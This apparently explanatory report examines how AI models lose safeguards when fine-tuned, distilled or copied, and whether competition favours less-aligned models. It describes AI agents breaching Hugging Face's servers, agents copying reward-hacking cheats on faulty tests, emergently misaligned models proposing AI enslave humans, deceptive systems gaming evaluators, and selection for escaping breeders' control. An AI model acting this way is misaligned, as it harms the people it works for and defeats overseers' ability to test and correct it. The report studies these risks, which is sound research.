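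Sometimes the provider doesn't know that its own agents are responsible. Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the breach became public, to ask as a customer whether the intruders had reached its data. An internal alert on 19 July started the investigation that identified OpenAI's agents as the intruders, and the company announced this on 21 July. One of OpenAI's teams had seen some of the warning signs in late May.

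During those five days in July, most people would probably have classified the breach as deliberate misuse. Hugging Face had written that it matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the security industry had long predicted. The traces on its servers showed that the intruder was skilled and persistent, but not whether a person had intended the attack. Delangue said afterwards that the company had suspected a leading AI developer because the agent was so sophisticated. A less capable agent might not have raised that suspicion, and if its owner had never come forward, people might still attribute the breach to criminals.

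Harm from careless operators is probably the hardest kind to find. People don't report a cancelled order to the police, and the provider can't see it if the model runs on the firm's own machine. The supplier may treat it as a software fault and restart the system. Even an investigator who suspected the model might not be able to identify the derivative, since so many have no description. Shambaugh's case became public largely because the agent attacked someone who recognised it as an AI agent, had time to investigate and already wrote a blog.

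## What happens to safeguards when models are copied and modified

Public incidents reveal little about modified models, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers alter a model and measure how its behaviour changes. An exact copy refuses the same requests as the original because training put the refusals into the weights. But on a private machine, those refusals are the only safeguards left, and they are fairly easy to lose.

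### Deliberate removal

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave an early measure of the cost of removing safeguards. They spent less than $0.20 fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service, then tested the result on 330 harmful instructions. A second AI model scored the answers, and the share that got the worst possible score rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Meta's open-weight Llama 2, the share rose from 0.3% to as much as 80%.

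GPT-3.5 Turbo was a hosted model, so its weights never left OpenAI. Permission to fine-tune was enough.

Both models are old, but removing safeguards still works. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), an AI security company's survey of stripped models, cites a 2025 study in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Tech Against Terrorism found higher rates, 89% and 100%, for its two stripped models, so some stripped models evidently still refuse some unsafe requests.

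Removing safeguards also takes less skill than it used to. It required a working knowledge of a model's internals until late 2025, when someone released a program that automated the job. People published about 89 newly stripped models a month in the 22 months before the release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. 10a Labs traces 54% of the new ones in early 2026 to the program. Even without those, more stripped models appeared each month than before the release, so the program probably doesn't explain the whole increase. That conclusion is somewhat uncertain, because about a fifth of all the stripped models carry no record of how they were made.

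### Accidental loss

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the same models on harmless data from Alpaca, a popular collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers. The share of worst-scoring answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. (GPT-3.5 Turbo started higher than in the first test because the researchers gave it different standing instructions.) Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped, but the rate was still about 20%.

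The same thing happens to newer models. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 versions of eight chat models by fine-tuning them on only harmless data. Refusals weakened in 84 of the versions, meaning that each complied with at least ten percentage points more of the harmful requests than its parent did. The type of data made a large difference, as the results for seven of the models show. Each dataset has 21 versions because the researchers trained each of the seven models on it three times.

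| Training data | Contents | Versions with weakened refusals | Typical rise in compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Everyday instructions and answers | 21 of 21 | 22 points |
| Dolly | Everyday instructions and answers | 18 of 21 | 22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | Programming instructions and answers | 15 of 21 | 15 points |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 3 of 21 | A few points at most, but 23 to 35 in one model |
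| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | A few points at most |

Across all versions, 81 of the 90 trained on instructions had weakened refusals, compared with three of the 48 trained on maths or medical questions. Cao and colleagues do not establish the cause, but one plausible explanation is that training on thousands of requests, each followed by a helpful answer, teaches a model to help with any request that follows.

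Chance also affects how well safeguards survive further training. Across repeated runs of the same training on the same model, with only the random starting conditions changed, compliance with harmful requests differed by as much as 26 points. A developer who follows a training procedure that produced a safe model for someone else therefore still has to test the result.

For each original model, the researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied it unchanged to every modified version of that model. At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 modified versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, the median separation was 38% of its original size in the versions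 with weakened refusals and 87% in the others.

The weakened models still encode the information that a request is harmful, but it leads to a refusal less often. This is useful to a provider because a monitor built on the original model's internal activity could keep working after a customer fine-tunes the model. However, the probe was less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources, and the experiments covered models of at most 32 billion parameters.

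Accidental loss of safeguards links the two threat models. A school that fine-tunes a chatbot to teach history may never notice that the chatbot has become less likely to refuse harmful requests, since few pupils will ask for help with a crime. Those who do are more likely to get it. This changes little for a determined attacker, who can already download a model whose safeguards someone deliberately removed, so the added danger comes mostly from people who use whatever chatbot is at hand.

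### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Lost refusals don't explain why a model would cancel insulin orders, but a different set of experiments comes closer. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw that no comment mentioned. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

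The modified model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. When asked eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. In some answers it proposed that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. After the same training, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time, while weaker models almost never did. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Other groups have produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or examples of cheating on tasks.

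Betley and colleagues ran comparisons to find out what caused the effect. Training on secure code didn't produce it, and training on the same insecure code didn't either when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a security class. The researchers infer that the apparent intent behind the code matters, since hiding a flaw from a user is more hostile than supplying one on request.

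The third comparison used models fine-tuned to stop refusing. These complied with harmful requests but did not become broadly misaligned. The models trained on insecure code did become broadly misaligned, but they usually still refused openly harmful requests. In these experiments, a model could become less aligned in one sense without becoming less aligned in the other, so a test of a model's refusals is a poor guide to how it behaves unprompted.

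It is unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. The researchers graded models' answers to a few odd questions, and they acknowledge that this may not predict practical harm. The training data were also mostly artificial. A real company's code has some security flaws, but a follow-up study that Betley and colleagues describe found that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure, and few companies' code is that bad. A business that fine-tunes a model on records of past shortcuts, such as alarms that staff silenced without checking, might be in more danger, but that is speculation.

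### What distillation passes on

Distillation can copy an ability without copying the safeguards, because a student model learns from whichever answers the distiller collects. Someone who wants a rival's programming ability will collect answers to programming questions, so the student will see almost no refusals unless the distiller adds safety training.

The Alpaca results are a small test of this, since an earlier OpenAI model wrote the answers in that collection. Models trained on those answers learned to answer and lost some of their refusals. But they already had safeguards before this training. A model built mainly by distillation may start with none, and the Alpaca experiments don't show how such a model would behave.

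A student may also acquire traits that nobody can see in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). In their simplest experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write only number sequences. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

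Misalignment passed to students in the same way. The researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on the insecure code, had it write number sequences, and discarded any that contained one of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the rest gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out solutions to school maths problems. The researchers discarded 56% of the solutions, keeping only those that were correct and looked harmless, but the student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time.

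This worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model or from closely matched ones. A mathematical argument helps to explain why. Suppose both start with identical weights and the teacher's training changes them by a small amount, *d*. Let *J* be a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its own weights change by *c* × *J*ᵀ*Jd*, where *c* is a positive number and *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the two changes point the same way, we take their dot product:

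student's change · teacher's change = *c* × |*Jd*|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, whatever the input was, so the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, except in the rare case where *Jd* is zero. The argument would fail if the two models had started with different weights, because their tables would differ. The argument also covers only a single small step, so it doesn't show what happens over a long training run.

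That gap matters because other researchers have found the effect fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested two small open-weight models. LoRA is a popular kind of fine-tuning that needs relatively little computing power because it trains a small set of additions to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest when the additions were medium-sized and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one case, a student model chose the wolf 50% of the time when the standing instructions matched those from its training, and 13% of the time when the researchers left them out.

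However, Nief and colleagues studied harmless preferences in these tests, and they could not see how OpenAI's fine-tuning service works, where the effect had been most reliable. Two other papers also suggest that the effect is not specific to one training method. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that a stronger version of the technique did transfer traits when researchers trained all the weights. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misaligned teachers passed on misalignment under three different training methods, and that filtering, which was tried with one of them, did not prevent it.

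Even if the effect did depend on LoRA, it would still matter for the spread of modified models, because people who modify models on a small budget often use LoRA. They also often train one model on the output of another from the same family, which meets the condition of a shared base model. Hidden traits are less of a risk for a company that distils a competitor's unrelated model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found the same limit for abilities. Training a student model on a more capable related model's answers to general instructions raised the student's accuracy at counting letters from about 27% to 60%, but a student with a different base model did not improve.

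*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible partial remedy, a fine-tuning method that keeps the student model close to its original behaviour early in training. In models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, it substantially reduced the transfer of unwanted traits and preserved much of the intended improvement. The method would help only people who knew about the problem and chose to use it.

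### Counting the stripped models

10a Labs tried to count the models in circulation that people had deliberately stripped of safeguards. Its researchers searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 sorted these and rejected about 30% as irrelevant. The rest included 3,471 original stripped models, 8,164 compressed copies (about 2.4 for each original), 547 merged models and 178 datasets for malicious training.

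Stripping safeguards from models and copying the stripped models are mostly done by different people. At least 1,055 accounts had published an original stripped model, and 61% of them had published only one. Copying is far more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. The number of copies per original also varies widely. One producer's 192 models had about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each.

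Deleting an original model does not affect its copies. A compressed copy is a complete model in its own file, so it runs without the original. It usually belongs to someone else's account and may also be on another website. If Hugging Face deleted all 3,471 originals, the 8,164 compressed copies, about 70% of the combined total, would remain.

Deleting the copies at the three busiest accounts would remove more at once, so those accounts are an obvious target for enforcement by hosting platforms. But anyone could make new copies from the originals. After the count, one of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs writes that other copies remain elsewhere, which is likely. But it didn't count again after the removal, so we don't know how much harder the models became to find.

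The researchers also searched GitHub, the largest public site for sharing program code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a stripped model. They classified 411, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. They called the other 75% ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37% of the total. Document-processing programs made up about 16%, as did security tools, which may help either attackers or defenders.

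The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, months before the program that made it easy to strip safeguards appeared. A single family of models, which one popular registry offers by default, is used in 30% of the applications. Developers seem to use whatever is easiest to install, so the number of stripped models available is a poor measure of how much people use them.

These figures have serious limits:

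- One AI model classified everything in a single pass. No human checked a sample, so nobody knows how many entries it wrongly included or left out.
- The counts are of pages on Hugging Face, and several pages may hold the same weights.
- The search covered Hugging Face and public code on GitHub. It missed other sites, private collections and models whose makers didn't advertise what they had done.
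- Many of the applications may have few users. The 1,643 had about 11,600 "stars" between them, GitHub's mark of approval, or roughly seven each.

About 41% of the models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. Removing a small model's refusals doesn't give it the knowledge of a large one, so most of these models would probably be little help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. They could still write abusive messages or simple scams.

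### Changing descriptions in the family trees

Models deliberately stripped of safeguards are a tiny share of all models. In 2025, Laufer and colleagues studied a much broader sample, arranging 1.86 million models into family trees that show how models' descriptions change from parent to child. Siblings' descriptions resembled each other more than they resembled their parent's. Random changes would have produced the opposite result, because two sets of changes separate siblings from each other and only one separates each sibling from the parent. The finding suggests that changes are fast and directed, with different people altering a model in much the same way.

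Licences are one safeguard that can weaken when models are modified. About 15% of fine-tuned models carried a different licence from their parent, usually a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the terms. Gemma derivatives that changed licence most often moved to one without such conditions, perhaps sometimes in breach of the original. A licence is a weak safeguard at best, since criminals will ignore it, but honest users can learn from it what the developer prohibits.

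Descriptions also roughly halve in length from parent to child, a drop of about 5,000 characters on average. About 30% of derivatives' descriptions contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". Siblings may look so alike partly because the same software wrote their descriptions.

Laufer and colleagues compared labels and text but did not test how any model behaved, so these findings do not measure alignment. The length of a model's description does not show whether the model is safe or the description is accurate. The trees also do not show whether less-aligned versions win more users than their relatives.

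Researchers would have to give the same tests to parent models, their children and their grandchildren to find out whether safeguards decay over successive modifications. Cao and colleagues did this for a single generation. Later generations matter because the losses can compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each modification had a 30% chance of weakening a model's refusals and nobody repaired the damage. After four modifications, only 24% of models would still have their refusals intact. The real share might be higher, because some people add safety training, or lower, because the maker of a derivative can rarely tell what earlier makers did.

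### Bad behaviour that spreads without copying

In every case so far, a model's weights changed, or someone copied weights that had already changed. AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another while they run, with no change to any weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents. (Reward hacking means cheating to pass an automated check.)

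Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code was bound to fail. Their instructions were not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task properly. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Others could open a record of their teammates' work, marked "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

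Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label acts as permission, and that even a rejected cheat shows agents a method that gets past the test.

Cheating also spread through larger groups. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2% of the time. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12%.

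The effect wore off quickly once agents could no longer see the cheat. Agents that moved to a new problem within the same conversation cheated 70% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat and 32% of the time otherwise. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Restarting agents with a clean record may therefore be enough to stop the spread, but restarting a derivative with altered weights does not undo the changes to those weights.

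The results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But in another team's experiments, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the set-up. Most of Vaid's experiments used one OpenAI model and a cheat the researcher had planted, and all used the same sort of programming task.

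When misbehavior spreads by contact between agents, the diffusion arithmetic is less reliable, because it assumes a fixed rate of failures per task. An agent that almost never misbehaves when tested alone may misbehave most of the time among agents that already have. The 1,200 agents that exchanged messages before the attack on Hugging Face were in such a group. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents warn the others before then.

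Contact could still lead to lasting changes. Developers often have a model attempt many solutions to a task and then train it on the ones that succeed. A cheat that passes the automated check counts as a success, so the next model could learn it from the training data, and every later copy would inherit it. Vaid leaves open whether training on such cheats would produce lasting misalignment.

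## Whether competition favours less-aligned models

Modification keeps producing less-aligned versions of AI models, but they won't necessarily become common. In biology, most mutations that have any effect are harmful, and natural selection tends to remove them. The share of less-aligned models will grow only if people copy and install them more often than the alternatives. Some researchers expect competition to favour less-aligned models, and others expect the opposite.

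### What natural selection requires

Natural selection can act on anything, with or without DNA, that multiplies by copying, varies, passes its variations on, and leaves more or fewer copies because of them. AI models meet all four conditions to some extent.

| Condition | How AI models meet it | Where the comparison with living things is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Anyone who has the weights can copy them cheaply and exactly | Models mostly depend on people to copy them |
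| Variation | People fine-tune, merge, compress and distil models | People make most changes for a purpose, while mutations are random |
| Inheritance | A derivative keeps much of what its parent learned | Developers also borrow data and methods from unrelated models, which tangles the lines of descent |
| Different rates of copying | Some models attract far more users and derivatives than others | A model may owe its success to price or publicity, not to how it behaves |

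Laufer and colleagues' family trees of Hugging Face models are good evidence of variation and inheritance. Hintze (2026) explains in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that copying alone isn't enough for evolution, because selection has no differences to act on when every copy is identical.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each trained model as the equivalent of an organism, and the adjustments within a training run as that organism's growth. Selection happens afterwards, when people build on some models and abandon others.

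If AI models meet the four conditions, selection can act on them, but the conditions do not determine which traits it will favour. Dog breeders, for example, have used selection to produce both lapdogs and fighting dogs.

### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour selfish AI. By "selfish" he means that an AI system behaves in ways that help it spread, often harming others, whether or not it intends anything.

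In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their AI agents never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell theirs not to get caught. The less constrained agents have the same options as the others, plus some illegal ones, so they will generally do better and rivals will copy them. He expects other unwelcome traits to spread in similar ways. A system that only seems useful can still win customers, and a system that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to replace.

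The argument about options depends on whether breaking the law is profitable. Suppose an illegal shortcut earns a firm $1,000, but getting caught costs it $50,000. If the chance of getting caught is 1%, the shortcut earns $500 on average, but at 5% it loses $1,500. Competition would therefore favour the lawbreaking agent over the law-abiding one only where enforcement is weak.

Hendrycks also argues that competition has already made AI less safe. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Modern models learn from data in ways that even their developers don't fully understand. This history shows developers giving up transparency for better performance, but not customers preferring models that misbehave.

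### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, an April 2026 article in PNAS by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. Its abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, distinguishes two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, humans set the criteria and control which systems reproduce, as when a laboratory tests fifty versions of a model and builds on the best one. In the "ecosystem" scenario, AI systems reproduce in an open environment, and those that leave the most copies become the most common, whether or not people want them to. Even very simple programs have evolved cheating and parasitism under such conditions.

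*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why breeders might lose control of AI systems. Unless breeders control reproduction perfectly, their control selects most strongly for whatever helps a system escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Farmers have also bred animals for traits that don't help them escape, such as producing more milk, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might help a system escape.

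As their main remedy, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose "absolute and complete" centralised human control over AI reproduction. They would also restrict replication and treat model variants as genetic material. Such control would be very hard to extend to weights that people have already downloaded.

#### Boudry's objection

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this overstates how close AI is to evolving dangerously. He had already answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*, written with Simon Friederich. The paper argues that blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures, but that breeders can select for the opposite. Owners often kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding, so many breeds have become gentle. Companies, regulators and customers mostly want AI that is helpful and obedient, and they still decide which systems to develop and release.

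*Evolvable AI* replies that this comparison assumes central control. With open-weight models, copying is easy and many people decide what to copy, which "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced today's crops and breeds. A criminal who picks a model for fraud is also choosing it for a purpose. Boudry adds that laboratories retrain models that deceive people, so deception seems to reduce a model's chances of having successors. He made much the same case in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* and in a PNAS commentary.

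This is a good answer to the prediction that the market will produce power-hungry AI, but a weaker one to the concern about careless operators, because people can select for a trait without wanting it. The office manager chose the ordering model because it was cheap, and also got its tendency to cancel orders. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Retraining also can't fix copies outside the laboratory's control.

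Boudry agrees that self-replicating AI agents should probably be illegal. He expects some AI systems to escape human control eventually, but thinks the result would resemble the long contest between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has never produced a true catastrophe.

#### The reply and the call for thresholds

In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that even careful breeding can go wrong, because breeders will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. Such tests can also miss rare faults in routine work. They also say that making a system more useful tends to make it harder to control. They cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without permission. But exact copies don't evolve, and Hintze finds that large models can't yet feasibly reproduce by training varied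 offspring.

They also appeal to the precautionary principle, arguing that society should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. However, the version they quote, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, concerns "cost-effective measures". It supports early action, but absolute central control would be expensive and intrusive, so its supporters would still have to show that the benefits justify the expense and intrusion.

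Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but say that regulators can't use it until somebody makes it measurable. They would assess whether an AI system:

- can replicate or start new instances of itself;
- passes on its prompts, memories, tools or code;
- has ways of varying, such as rewriting or merging;
- faces selection, for example by benchmarks, sales or the need to evade removal;
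- has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud computers or robots.

Developers of high-impact agents would also have to keep records of each system's ancestry. They could release a system only under conditions such as supervising its deployment and setting shutdown tests in advance.

These conditions are easier to check than whether something is an "ecosystem", but they are mostly yes-or-no rules, and Rana and Singh don't specify how much variation or selection is too much. The list also suits AI that spreads by itself better than AI that people install. The ordering model can't replicate, and it spread because thousands of managers installed it, so an assessor might well rate it low-risk. The ancestry records would be more useful in that case.

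### When breeders rely on tests

Human breeders of AI systems may also reward the wrong trait by mistake. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a future in which AI systems design their successors while humans decide how much computing power each system's descendants get. That share of computing power is the system's "fitness". Fitness in this model can fall towards zero over time, but it approaches the highest level within reach if fitness has an upper limit and every system has some minimum chance of leaving a permanent line of exact copies.

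Harris shows that if each system's score is its real usefulness plus whatever it gains by deceiving evaluators, selection favours both usefulness and deception. For example, an honest system with a usefulness of 8 scores 8, while a deceptive one with a usefulness of 7 and 2 points from deception scores 9 and gets the computing power. Harris suggests rewarding performance on well-defined tasks instead of relying on human judgement. That would remove one way to cheat, but systems may also try to cheat automated scorers, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how one worked.

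*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies a similar problem using simulated models instead of real AI models. Each simulated model is a collection of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for its true value to the world and another for how good it looks on an alignment test. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but does harm. Models that score better on the test are more likely to be parents of the next generation, and the true value of their beliefs has no direct effect on their chances.

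The accuracy of the test matters a great deal. If *ρ* is the correlation between how good a belief looks and how good it is, then in the simplest version the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is:

deceptive share = 1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*) / 2π

This gives 25% when the test is uninformative and about 10% when the correlation is 0.8. After selection, the average share was about 35% with an uninformative test and zero with a perfect one. Selecting more aggressively for high scores mainly made the population settle faster and barely changed the final share, so in this simulation the share depended more on what breeders measured than on how strongly they selected for it.

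In a later version, Eicher drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of them, deceptive beliefs made up about 32% at the end. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the final one also counts some beliefs from the neutral cluster that look good but do slight harm. By that measure, the starting share was probably already above 10%.

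The simulation also included remedies. Used alone, tests that adapted to catch common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' true value. Evaluators that steadily improved cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell, which Eicher considers a commercial problem. Combining both remedies with random changes to the models' beliefs cut the share by 8.7 points, raised true value and left scores about the same. No other option tested improved safety without lowering scores, but the simulation didn't include pairs of remedies.

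The simulated evaluators all use the same criteria, each belief contributes independently to a model's score, and no customers compare prices. The results are therefore better evidence of how laboratories choose among their own models than of what happens after release.

### How a small advantage adds up

A simple model shows how much could depend on the market. Divide the copies in use into aligned and less-aligned ones, and let *r* be the number of less-aligned copies for each aligned copy. Each generation multiplies this ratio by 1 + *s*, where *s* is the less-aligned copies' advantage in being copied. After *t* generations:

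*r*ₜ = *r*₀ × (1 + *s*)ᵗ

If less-aligned copies start with a 1% share, the ratio is 1 to 99. They reach half of the total when the ratio is 1 to 1, so it has to grow 99-fold:

*t* = ln 99 / ln(1 + *s*)

With *s* = 0.05, the less-aligned share takes about 94 generations to grow from 1% to 50%, and with *s* = 0.5 it takes about 11. The early growth is easy to overlook. At *s* = 0.05, the share takes about 49 generations to reach 10%, and then only 45 more to reach 50%. If *s* is negative, the share shrinks. At *s* = −0.05, it would fall from 50% to 1% in about 90 generations.

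*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) defines a generation as one cycle of improving a model or agent. If a cycle takes a month, 94 generations would take almost eight years, which leaves time for laws and better products, while 11 would take less than a year. The advantage probably wouldn't stay constant, since a series of accidents could put customers off.

This mathematical model leaves out aligned models that become less aligned through modification. Suppose that happens to a fraction *u* of aligned copies in each generation and nobody repairs them. When *s* is negative and *u* is smaller than |*s*|, the less-aligned share settles at *u* / |*s*|. With *u* = 0.01 and *s* = −0.05, that is 20%, even though customers prefer the aligned models. If *u* is at least |*s*|, less-aligned copies eventually replace the aligned ones.

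Harris derives the Price equation, a standard tool in evolutionary biology, which combines the same two effects. The change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness, plus the average change between parents and offspring. Boudry's argument is mainly about the covariance. The experiments in which harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals are about the change from parent to offspring, and they suggest that *u* can be large for at least some kinds of training. Selection by customers would have to outweigh that loss, or developers would have to repair it.

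### What sets the advantage

Price may matter more than alignment. If only the less-aligned version runs on a cheap machine, it can spread without anyone preferring its behaviour. Similarly, a harmful gene can spread when it sits close to a useful one, because organisms inherit the two together.

Fewer refusals attract some customers and put off others. A security tester may be tired of a model that refuses legitimate work, while a school would prefer to keep the refusals. So *s* could be positive among security testers and negative among schools, and an average over all users would hide the difference.

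Unreliable models should lose customers, but only when the customers notice. In the earlier calculation, each operator of a faulty model had about a 3.6% chance of causing a serious failure in a year. Suppose the model's low price would otherwise give it a 10% advantage per year, and every operator who has a failure abandons it. Then:

1 + *s* = 1.10 × (1 − 0.036) ≈ 1.06

The faulty model still gains market share. To cancel its price advantage, about 9% of operators would have to leave it each year, or roughly five for every two that had a failure. This would require operators who hadn't had a failure to hear about the failures of others.

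Aviation shows that competition can favour safety. Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines compete on safety because passengers care about it, and because accidents bring investigations, lawsuits and lost business. Lawsuits over security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over time, despite early predictions that competition between suppliers would erode its standards.

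The comparison is less reassuring for AI models that work out of public view. A plane crash kills the airline's own customers and makes the news, while a model that cancels an insulin order hurts a patient who never chose the model and may not know it exists. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors because it has many uses and its workings are opaque. Liability could make up for some of this, but only where investigators can trace the harm.

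### Evidence on who is winning

Some evidence suggests that *s* is negative among the largest developers. Boudry cites Will Rinehart, who argues that competition to release models has also created strong incentives to build better alignment tools, and that models have scored better on alignment tests over time. But developers choose models partly by such tests, so some of the improvement may reflect models getting better at passing the tests rather than becoming more aligned, as in the simulation.

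Gray Swan's tests of AI agents, by contrast, are weak evidence that customers do not strongly punish cheating. If they did, the wide gap between the best and worst models would be surprising. However, the results came out only in December 2026, so customers had had little chance to act on them.

The number of stripped open-weight models has grown rapidly, but this does not show that they have an advantage. If stripped models grew by 10% a month and comparable ordinary models by 12%, there would be more stripped models every month, but their ratio to ordinary models would fall by about 1.8% a month. To find the sign of *s*, researchers would need to compare models of similar ability, price and age that differ in their safeguards or in how often they misbehave, and track how many people use each one. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because a model that someone tries once and deletes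 counts the same as one that processes a thousand orders a day.

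## Whether to release model weights openly

People can choose among derivatives of a model only after its developer publishes the weights. The developer then no longer controls who uses the model, how they modify it or which versions spread. Opponents of open release object to this loss of control, while some supporters consider it the main benefit.

### The case for release

Some safety research requires access to the weights, because researchers who study a model's internal workings have to read and change its parameters, which hosted services rarely allow. Thinking Machines, an American company that published the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, points out in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that researchers learned how shallow refusals are only because they could examine open weights directly. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight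 AI Model Risk Management* that DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

Open weights also make AI cheaper. Partly for this reason, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged American lawmakers in December 2026 to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would most hurt firms that can't afford the fees of the largest American laboratories. It cites an estimate by the investment firm A16Z that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones.

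A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone, and a remote clinic can run one without an internet connection. Communities can fine-tune a model for a language that large companies neglect. Open weights appeal to governments because they offer independence. A country whose public services rely on a foreign hosted model could lose access to it through sanctions, a price rise or a change in the provider's policy, but nobody can take back weights that the country has already downloaded.

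Defenders benefit too, since they can adapt a model to their own systems and run it on confidential code. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest in finding and fixing software flaws, had fine-tuned a model for the task. When the Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it also published a record of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai hadn't yet published the weights, so the record is evidence that a capable model helps defenders but only weak evidence that they need to download it.

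The last argument is that wide access to capable models makes it harder for one group to dominate the rest, at least where other people have the computers to run a strong model. If a few companies and governments hold all the capable models, they decide who may use them and on what terms.

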